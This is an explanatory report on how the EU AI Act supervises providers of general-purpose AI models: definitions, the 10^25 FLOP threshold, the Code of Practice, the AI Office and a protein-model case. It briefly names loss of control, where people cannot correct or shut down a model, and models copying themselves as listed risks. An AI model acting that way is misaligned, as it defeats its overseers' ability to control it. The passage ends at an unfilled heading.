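# Supervision of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk: duties, documentation and the public interests they protect

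## The European rules, the companies they bind and the authority that supervises them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies directly in every member state. Most of its provisions concern finished AI products and are stricter for more dangerous uses, so a program that screens job applicants is subject to strict requirements and a spam filter to almost none. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which many such products run, and the companies that develop them. The European Commission, the Union's executive, supervises those companies through its AI Office and has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

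### Models and systems

Article 3 of the Act sets out its definitions, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Point 63 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the developer brings the model to customers, for example by offering it for download or selling access online.

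This definition contains no numerical threshold, but the European Commission gives one in its published answers on its guidelines for model providers. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure computation) and if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. The threshold is only an indication. A large model that could only transcribe speech would probably fall outside the definition because it lacks generality, and a smaller but versatile model could fall within it.

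An AI system is what people use. Point 1 of Article 3 describes it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model becomes part of a system once someone adds other components, such as an interface, instructions, filters and connections to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models, which are general-purpose AI models. A recruitment tool that a software firm builds on the same models is also a system, but with a single purpose. A weakness in a model can appear in every product that uses it, which is the main practical reason for regulating models separately.

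### Providers and downstream providers

The duties of Chapter V fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even if the model is free. If a company pays a contractor to train a model and then releases it under its own brand, the company, not the contractor, is the provider. In an earlier set of answers, the European Commission confirmed that the rules apply to anyone placing such a model on the Union market, wherever the company is based.

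A downstream provider builds an AI system around a model. The model usually comes from another company under contract, but Article 3(68) also covers a company that uses its own. OpenAI is therefore both the provider of its GPT models and the downstream provider of ChatGPT.

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data, which developers call fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's interpretation, such a company becomes the provider of a model only if its modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Even above the threshold, the company has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The rule keeps thousands of small firms out of Chapter V, but computation is a rough measure of a modification's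 effect. A modification that uses little computation can still alter how a model behaves, and the company that makes it may be responsible only for the system built on the modified model.

### Placing on the market

Under points 9 and 10 of Article 3, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. Selling access through a programming interface, offering a download and providing a cloud service all count. The European Commission also counts building the model into the company's own application, and using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

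The rule would cover an insurer that trained its own general-purpose model and let it decide customers' claims. It does not cover a laboratory that tries out an unfinished model in its research department, since point 63 excepts models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The wording is less clear about a developer whose staff use an unreleased model every day to write the software of a paid service. Whether that use is "essential" to the service is open to argument, and the answer matters because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. The Act does provide some supervision before release, since a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computation threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this while training is still under way.

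The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Christoph Winter, general editor of a commentary on Chapter V, said in *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

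### The two tiers of duties

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give downstream providers the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training. Article 54 requires providers from outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a model on the market. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware that holds it.

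Systemic risk means, in short, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is this capable. That is a hundred times the amount the Commission uses as an indicator of a general-purpose model.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public and without charging for it, are exempt from the documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. They must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. Neither exemption applies if the model poses systemic risk.

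artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that the second tier contains 5 to 15 companies worldwide. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave figures that fit this estimate in October 2026, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission had sent questions about safety to around 10 companies with the most advanced models, and about copyright and training data to around 20. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms.

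### The dates, and the amendments of July 2026

The duties of model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an older model may until then lack the documentation required for newer ones.

During the year without enforcement, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them about how they handle systemic risk. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and says it means to intensify them, keeping its formal powers in reserve. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI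 Office soon used the mildest of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

Days before enforcement began, the Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It is best known for delaying the requirements for high-risk AI systems. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, 12 months later than planned. The regulation also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

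Model providers got no such delay. Enforcement against them started on the original date, and the definitions of general-purpose AI model, systemic risk and provider did not change. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, says that "nothing already in force was rolled back". That is a fair description of Chapter V but slightly overstated for the Act as a whole, since the legislators also softened an existing duty on companies to make sure that their staff understand AI.

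Two of the changes affect the supervision of models. One widened the AI Office's responsibility for AI systems, and the other removed the Commission's power to formally approve codes of practice.

### The AI Office

Under Article 3(47), the AI Office is a function of the Commission rather than an independent agency, and every reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The people who examine model providers therefore work for the institution that also conducts the Union's trade policy, and fines on American technology companies have become a trade issue. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that President Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

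The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models. A national authority cannot enforce Chapter V against a model provider, but it can ask the AI Office to request information on its behalf. National authorities supervise most AI systems, though the Omnibus widened the exceptions. The AI Office already supervised systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. Its competence now extends to cases where one company in a group develops the model and another the system, and to AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some sectors that have their own supervisors. One authority can therefore examine both a big developer's model and its chatbot, which helps when it is unclear which of the two caused a problem.

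The Office has a modest staff. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that it had 145 people in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 people, subject to the 2027 budget. The legislators stated that the Office should have adequate resources, subject to the budget procedure, but only in a recital of the Omnibus, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had publicly urged the Commission to use its powers early, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement and argued that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

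The AI Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and on reports of violations that people working with providers submit through a secure channel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Downstream providers can use a separate channel to complain about the companies whose models they use. They may notice a defect before the Office does, though a firm that depends on a supplier has reasons not to report it.

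### The Code of Practice

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 are short and general, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in the detail. The Code for general-purpose AI models has become the main working document of the regime. Independent experts wrote it in a process open to companies, researchers and civil society. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) gives their number as 13. They began in October 2024 and finished in July 2025, after three drafts. The Code has a chapter on transparency, one on copyright, and one on safety and security that concerns only models with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then judged the Code adequate.

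Signing the Code is voluntary. Euronews (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first signatories. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 that had signed the whole Code. By September the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had shrunk to 21, after eight small firms dropped off and one joined. The large developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI remained on the list.

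xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta declined altogether. According to Euronews, it complained that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe had chosen "the wrong path on AI". Meta was still absent from the list in September 2026, as were the large Chinese developers.

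Reports that Meta has accepted a European AI code, such as De Biase's *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026), concern a different code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content of June 2026. It covers the marking and labelling of synthetic text, images and sound.

Recital 41 of the Omnibus states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although some summaries credit signatories with one. Such a presumption would require the Commission to treat signatories as compliant until it could show otherwise. The Act reserves the phrase for harmonised standards, which European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists. The Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law. A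 provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the wording that Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces.

According to the same recital, the legislators removed the Commission's power to approve a code by an implementing act, a binding executive decision, because a code's legal effect was too limited to need one. Article 55(2) in Eduverse's version still refers to an "approved" code. This probably changes nothing in practice, because the recital states that providers should be able to rely on codes that have been "assessed as adequate", as this one has.

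Signing the Code does change the scrutiny a company can expect. For signatories, the European Commission (2025) undertook to focus on monitoring whether they keep to the Code. Other providers have to report the measures they have taken and explain why these are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Commission is therefore likely to judge even Meta's answers against the Code.

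A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. It would still be bound by Articles 53 and 55, but the AI Office would no longer receive its information in an agreed format. The Commission therefore has some reason to keep the Code acceptable to the companies it supervises, and will have to weigh this in the reviews of the Code it has promised to carry out at least every two years.

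## Systemic risk and how a model is classified as posing it

A provider owes the additional duties of Article 55 only if its model poses systemic risk. The Act uses that term both to sort models into two tiers and to describe the harms that providers in the upper tier must look for. The sorting depends almost entirely on a model's capabilities, which the Commission estimates from the computation used to train it. The rest of the definition matters mainly afterwards, when a provider has to decide which harms to assess.

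### The definition

In the European Commission's published text, Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build on a model and the people who use their products. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so an unlikely harm can count if it is severe enough.

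Under Article 3(64), high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition compares a model with other models and sets no fixed level of danger. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects the required level to change as capabilities increase. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, describes the standard as "deliberately broad" for this reason.

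A model can therefore drop out of the category because competitors have overtaken it, even though it could still help a weapon-maker as much as before. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers that predates the guidelines, partly justifies this by citing "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". That is plausible for some dangers; software companies, for example, can repair the flaws that last year's models could find. It is less plausible for biological weapons, because a society cannot protect itself against them as quickly.

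It is unclear whether discrimination meets the requirement that a systemic risk be "specific" to the most advanced capabilities. A provider could argue that it does not, because small and old models also reproduce prejudices from their training data. Yet the European Commission's *Recital 110* lists harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risk. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. A court might reconcile the recital with the requirement by asking whether advanced capabilities make the harm considerably worse, for instance because employers and banks entrust more decisions to a more capable model.

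The requirement that a risk spread along the value chain fits a flaw that turns up in thousands of products built on the same model. It fits less well when one group uses one copy of a model to design a pathogen, because the harm then spreads by infection and not through products. Recital 110 expressly mentions lower barriers to developing biological weapons, so the legislators clearly meant to include them. The most sensible reading is that the dangerous capability itself spreads along the value chain, since it reaches everyone who gets access to the model.

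The Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis. He criticises the definition for using both "high-impact" and "significant impact", which in his view leaves open where a risk must originate and how far it must affect the market. He asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. A company could concede that a risk is significant but deny that it is systemic.

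### Systemic risk in finance and in the Digital Services Act

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that a whole system will break down rather than one part. For example, when a bank fails, the banks that lent it money lose some of their assets and can fail in turn. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a legal article on the AI Act, points out that financial systemic risk arises inside the system, from the links between institutions. The AI Act also covers harm from a model's effects on the society around it, such as damage to elections or greater inequality. Financial regulators can study past crises, especially the 2008 crisis. Carey describes the systemic risks of AI as speculative and diffuse by comparison.

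AI has an equivalent of financial contagion. If hospitals, banks and public offices all use products built on one model, a flaw or outage in that model can affect them all at once. But the Act does not require a chain of failures for a risk to count as systemic. A single attack with a weapon designed with a model's help could be enough.

The Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms, also requires companies to manage systemic risks, but as Carey notes, it does not define them. The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A social network of that size must assess its risks even if its technology is ordinary. Under the AI Act, reach is a secondary criterion, and a laboratory with few customers can fall into the upper tier because its model is unusually capable. Palumbo, in *Systemic risk management as an emerging regulatory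 approach in EU digital legislation*, nevertheless treats the two laws as one distinctive approach to regulation. Both give a private company part of a public task by requiring it to find and limit dangers to society that arise from its own service.

### The four risks in the Code

Recital 110 contains a long and open list of examples. It includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, disinformation, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice is more definite and names four risks that every signatory must assess for every model in the upper tier:

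- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where a model makes it easier to develop or use such weapons or makes an attack worse;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large or sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or of important decision-makers.

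Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but they have more freedom to decide which ones are relevant to their model. Carey objected that drafts of the Code moved risks to fundamental rights from the compulsory list to a list for possible consideration. He expected companies to concentrate on what they can measure technically. The final Code has the same emphasis, since none of its four compulsory risks is discrimination or loss of privacy. The choice does have a legal advantage, because a provider would find it hard to argue that the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are not "specific" to advanced models. These dangers clearly grow with a model's capabilities.

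### Two routes to classification

Article 51 sets out two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, wording consolidated to 27 July 2026). Under point (a) of paragraph 1, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, as assessed with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks (standardised tests). The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Under point (b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel.

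For such a decision the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation for training, or substitutes for it such as cost, time and energy consumption;
- the types of input and output;
- the results of capability tests, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses in the Union, with a presumption of high impact from 10,000 registered business users;
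- the number of registered end users.

Carey objects that it is unclear whether a model must meet all these criteria or how much weight each one has. Recital 111 calls only for an "overall assessment", which leaves the European Commission wide discretion.

The figure of 10,000 business users is low for a model that sells well through a programming interface. The Commission could rely on it to designate a popular model of ordinary ability, such as one that many small firms use for customer service. The provider would have a good argument that Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. However, point (b) refers to "capabilities or an impact", and recital 111 treats wide reach as a sufficient ground on its own. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) is an external study of this criterion published by the Commission's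 Joint Research Centre.

The notification rules also leave a gap below the computation threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and it performs as well as the best models on the market. According to the guidelines, the model belongs to the upper tier from the moment it has those capabilities. But the European Commission also states that, until it adopts further benchmarks, a provider must notify it only when a model crosses the computation threshold or when the provider makes a very large modification to a model already in the upper tier. The company would therefore have to fulfil the duties of Article 55 without having to tell the Commission that its model exists. As written, Article 52(1) is stricter, because it requires notice of any model that meets point (a).

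### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. Because a company must reserve computing capacity well in advance for training on this scale, the guidelines expect it to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A company that plans a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP must therefore notify at the planning stage, months before it has a model to sell. It must state the figure to two significant digits and explain how it arrived at it. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep checking, since later training also counts.

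In its notification, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission will accept the argument only if it manifestly calls the presumption into question. Relevant evidence includes actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the model's design and data. The argument might succeed for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP when the leading models use many times more and score far higher in tests. Under the guidelines, a provider cannot argue that its own safeguards have made the model safe. In the Commission's view, safeguards reduce a risk that the model still poses, and they can fail or be removed.

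A provider that contests its model's classification must comply while it waits for the Commission's decision. If the Commission rejects its arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when the provider hears of the decision, and it must notify again if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear the provider and give it access to the file. These rules discourage providers from submitting weak rebuttals to gain time.

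The Commission can also designate a model without a notification. If a provider failed to report a model that met point (a), the Commission can fine the provider as well, and the duties apply retroactively from the date the model qualified. If the Commission designates a model on the basis of Annex XIII, the duties apply only from the day it informs the provider. Such a provider may ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

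Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline for the first version. The Commission reports that it has received information from the providers of the most advanced models since August 2025, so it should know about many of the models that belong on the list. Outside estimates give the public some idea of the list's length. Carey cites a figure of around 25 models above the threshold in 2025.

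### How to calculate the computation

Providers can estimate the computation from the hardware they used and its running time, or from the design of the model. A common approximation for the second approach is

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, one multiplication and one addition, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters.

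Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the threshold, so its provider has to notify the Commission. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The smaller model would exceed the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, because compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters.

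Computation after the main training run can also bring a model over the threshold. Recital 111 includes all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. The guidelines treat everything the same provider does to a model after the main run starts as part of that model's lifecycle. If the developer of the smaller model uses another 4 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it, the total rises to about 1.03 × 10^25 and the presumption applies, even if the developer gives the improved version a new name.

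### Companies that modify a model

If another company modifies the model, the one-third rule applies instead. For the model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that company would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to become a provider, which is more than the threshold for a new model. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of extra data takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. It acknowledges that few modifications reach the limit today and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

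If the company does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The company therefore needs to know whether the original poses systemic risk, which it can check in the published list. This substitute limit can be stricter than the normal one. For the model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, it is only about a quarter of the normal limit, so a supplier that does not disclose its training computation can increase its customers' duties.

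A company that modifies an upper-tier model beyond the limit becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, and must notify the Commission and meet the duties of Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen how so large a change would affect the risks. The developer could not have foreseen the effects of some small changes either, such as fine-tuning that takes little compute but removes a model's refusal to help with weapons. The one-third rule is only an indicator, and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore still treat a company that makes such a small change as a provider, but it would have to explain why it was departing from a number on which companies rely.

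### Computation as a proxy for capability

The case for a computation threshold, as it emerges from recital 111 and the guidelines, has four premises:

1. Systemic risks result from particularly advanced capabilities.
2. Nobody can know the full range of a model's capabilities until people use it, but the provider has to take precautions earlier.
3. More computation generally produces a more capable model, since it allows for more parameters and more training data.
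4. A provider can estimate the computation before training, and it can do so with reasonable ease.

If all four are true, computation is a useful provisional sign of systemic risk, and rebuttal and designation can correct its errors. Recital 111 likewise calls computation only "one of the relevant approximations", and the guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy".

Carey disputes the link between risk and advanced capabilities. He argues that a model below the threshold could still pose a systemic risk if a company built it into critical infrastructure, while one above it might pose none. The Act covers the infrastructure case through its rules for high-risk AI systems, which govern products according to their use. This is legally sound because a danger that comes from where a firm installs an ordinary model is not specific to high-impact capabilities. However, those rules do not begin to apply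 until December 2027, which leaves a gap in practice until then.

The link between computation and capability has weakened as training methods have improved. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only that part counts in the calculation. A model with 600 billion parameters, with 40 billion active at a time, needs about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. This is well below the threshold, even though the model can store far more knowledge than an ordinary model with 40 billion parameters.

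Distillation creates a similar problem, because a small model trained on a large model's answers acquires some of the large model's abilities with much less computation. Recital 111 partly accounts for this by counting the computation used to generate synthetic data. It does not mention the computation used to train the large model, which is usually greater.

Computation at the time of use is harder to fit into the rule. A developer can let a model work longer on each question, trying and checking several solutions. Carey observes that this can increase what a model can do by itself while its training computation stays the same or even falls. Two companies could offer the same model, one with a few seconds of work per question and the other with several hours, and the threshold would treat them alike. Annex XIII takes account of autonomy and access to tools, but only if the Commission opens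 a case.

These objections suggest a lower threshold, since dangerous capabilities require less computation every year. The growth of training runs suggests a higher one. The presumption is meant to identify the most advanced models, and many models above 10^25 FLOP are no longer among them when leading developers use far more than that. Carey counts 63 models that had reached 10^24 FLOP by December 2024, besides the 25 or so above 10^25. Lowering the threshold tenfold would thus have added dozens of models, most of them probably without systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. No single number can solve both problems, and a combination of computation and capability tests would work better.

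The Act allows for such a combination. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do this by delegated act, which amends or supplements details of a law without a new legislative procedure. In its earlier answers, the Commission mentioned a different value and additional thresholds as possibilities, and announced that the Joint Research Centre was studying how to classify models. The Omnibus did not change Article 51, and the text consolidated to 27 July 2026 still contains the original threshold of 10^25 FLOP and no added benchmark. When the Commission's enforcement powers began a week later, it still had to use this figure, which the legislators had described in 2024 as an initial threshold.

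### ESM3, a protein model outside the definition

A general-purpose model can miss the upper tier by falling below a numerical threshold, but a specialised model can fall outside Chapter V altogether, however dangerous it may be. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a biology model from the company EvolutionaryScale that works with the sequence, three-dimensional structure and function of proteins. A user enters what is known about a protein, and the model fills in the rest. This allows it to design proteins that do not exist in nature, for medicines or potentially for weapons. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

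Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing an agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that they based this judgement on the model's documentation, not on an experiment. They also cite researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real danger, since an attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and the skill to use it.

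The Commission can classify ESM3 as posing systemic risk only if it is a general-purpose model. Recital 98 of the Act supports treating it as one, because it attributes significant generality to models with at least a billion parameters and large amounts of training data. The guidelines weigh against this. Their indicator requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and they give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside. ESM3 does not process or generate human language, and although it performs many different tasks, all of them concern proteins.

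Before it published the guidelines, the Commission was more open to treating such models as general-purpose. In its earlier answers it wrote that a model can have significant generality even if its developer made it especially good at several tasks "in a specific domain". The guidelines also allow exceptions to their indicator. Designating ESM3 would therefore not contradict the Act, though it would depart from the Commission's current practice.

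Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version and conclude that it exceeds the Commission's threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models by an order of magnitude. But 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they mention yield only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The same approximation gives about 4.5 × 10^23 for the version with 98 billion parameters, which is much closer to their figure, so they probably meant that version. If so, the freely available model does not meet the Commission's indicator, both because it does not generate language and because its training used too little computation. All versions are far below 10^25 FLOP.

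The remaining route is designation under point (b) of Article 51(1). Annex XIII supports this, because it mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that the legislators had biological risks in mind. But the Commission would have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may be better than any of them at designing proteins, but it is useless for almost everything else. The Act does not specify whether excelling in one dangerous field is enough.

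Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission designate ESM3 on a broad reading of "generality" and drop or relax the language requirement in the guidelines. The Commission could do both without new legislation. They also discuss export controls, special rules for biotechnology, and an amendment that would let the Commission designate any model that meets the criteria of Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose. The amendment would close the gap most reliably but would take years. Designation would come too late for the copies of the small version that people have already downloaded, since no authority can recall them. It would be more useful for the larger versions, which the company still controls, and for future models.

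### The dispute over vagueness

Carey's main criticism is that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty. In his view, the legislators did not decide which dangers the law should prevent and made postponing that decision a permanent procedure. The definition of high-impact capabilities depends on the best models at the moment, the threshold is derived from past models, and the Commission can change both. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Carey describes the threshold as an empty formula that gives the impression of action without defining the risk.

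A company first needs to know whether the duties apply to it, and the compute threshold can settle this. A developer that plans to use 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP knows that it must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, however philosophers or judges interpret "systemic". The threshold is meant to decide who has to investigate the danger, not to explain it. Uncertainty remains for efficient models just below the threshold, popular models of ordinary ability, specialised models such as ESM3, and harms outside the Code's four risks.

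Carey also uses an example from fisheries, but it supports the other side better than his own. The Union once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, in line with the science of the time. Experts later suspected that removing the largest fish weakened the stock. Rules that write current knowledge into law can do harm when that knowledge changes, which is the best reason for a term that the authorities can adapt. The history of the AI Act gives another reason. The Commission proposed it well over a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the legislators had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. A closed list of AI risks in the original proposal would have been out of date before the law was passed.

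His criticism of delegation is stronger. Because Article 55 is so general, the Code determines much of what companies have to do, and model developers took part in the consultation on it. But independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission and the member states assessed it. Companies have more influence afterwards, when each decides which additional risks its model poses and how serious they are.

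Carey's remaining point is that the duties to assess systemic risk apply to models, not to the finished systems people encounter. Unless a system counts as high-risk, the company behind it has few duties beyond transparency. A firm could give an upper-tier model new tools and let it act unsupervised without having to carry out an assessment under Article 55. The AI Office's wider powers over systems since July 2026 make it easier to examine a developer's model and system together, but they do not extend Article 55 to systems.

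Flexibility also makes enforcement harder for the Commission. To fine a provider for ignoring a risk, it must show that the provider had a duty to assess that risk, and a company can defend itself by pointing to the unclear wording, as Karathanasis fears. The duty will be easier to show for biological weapons or cyberattacks, which recital 110 and the Code both name, than for discrimination or the dependence of whole industries on one model. The guidelines require the Commission to give reasons whenever it accepts or rejects a provider's rebuttal. If it published those reasons, with business secrets removed, other providers could learn from actual cases how it interprets systemic risk.

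## The public interests that supervision is meant to protect

The definition of systemic risk lists what a model might damage, from public health to society as a whole, and other provisions of the Act add democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The AI Office may restrict what a company does with its own model in order to protect these public interests. The Act does not rank them or state how much danger to each is acceptable, so someone else has to decide those questions.

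### Public interests, public goods and customers' interests

In law, a public interest is a purpose for which an authority may limit people's freedom, in this case a company's freedom to develop and sell a model. Recital 7 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, refers to "public interests as regards health, safety and fundamental rights". The recitals cover both material and immaterial harm, including physical, psychological, societal and economic harm. A court reviewing an AI Office decision would ask whether it serves such an interest and whether it restricts the company more than necessary.

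A public interest is different from what economists call a "public good", which is a good that is both non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can shut out those who have not paid). Biosecurity is an example of a public good. If a provider stops its model from helping people to make pathogens, everyone is safer, including people who have never heard of the provider, and one person's safety takes nothing from another's. A secure internet is similar, because everyone receives fewer attacks when fewer computers are infected. Markets supply too little of such goods because sellers cannot charge most of the people who benefit.

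Public interests and public goods overlap only in part. A dose of vaccine is rival and excludable, while the slower spread of disease that results from vaccination is a public good, and the public interest in health covers both. Freedom from discrimination is also a public interest, but it is excludable, because a law can protect one job applicant and not another. The economic argument for supervision therefore applies more directly to biological risks than to bias. Supervision of bias rests on rights that people hold whether or not protecting them is efficient.

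Customers have a private interest in a reliable, cheap model that keeps their data confidential. A bank that buys access to a model can test it, negotiate a contract and change supplier. The bank's interests often match the public's, since neither wants a model that leaks account details. But a customer may also ask a chatbot to turn a photograph of a colleague into a fake nude. If the chatbot complies, the customer is satisfied, but the image harms the colleague, who has no contract to rely on.

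### The interests named in the Act

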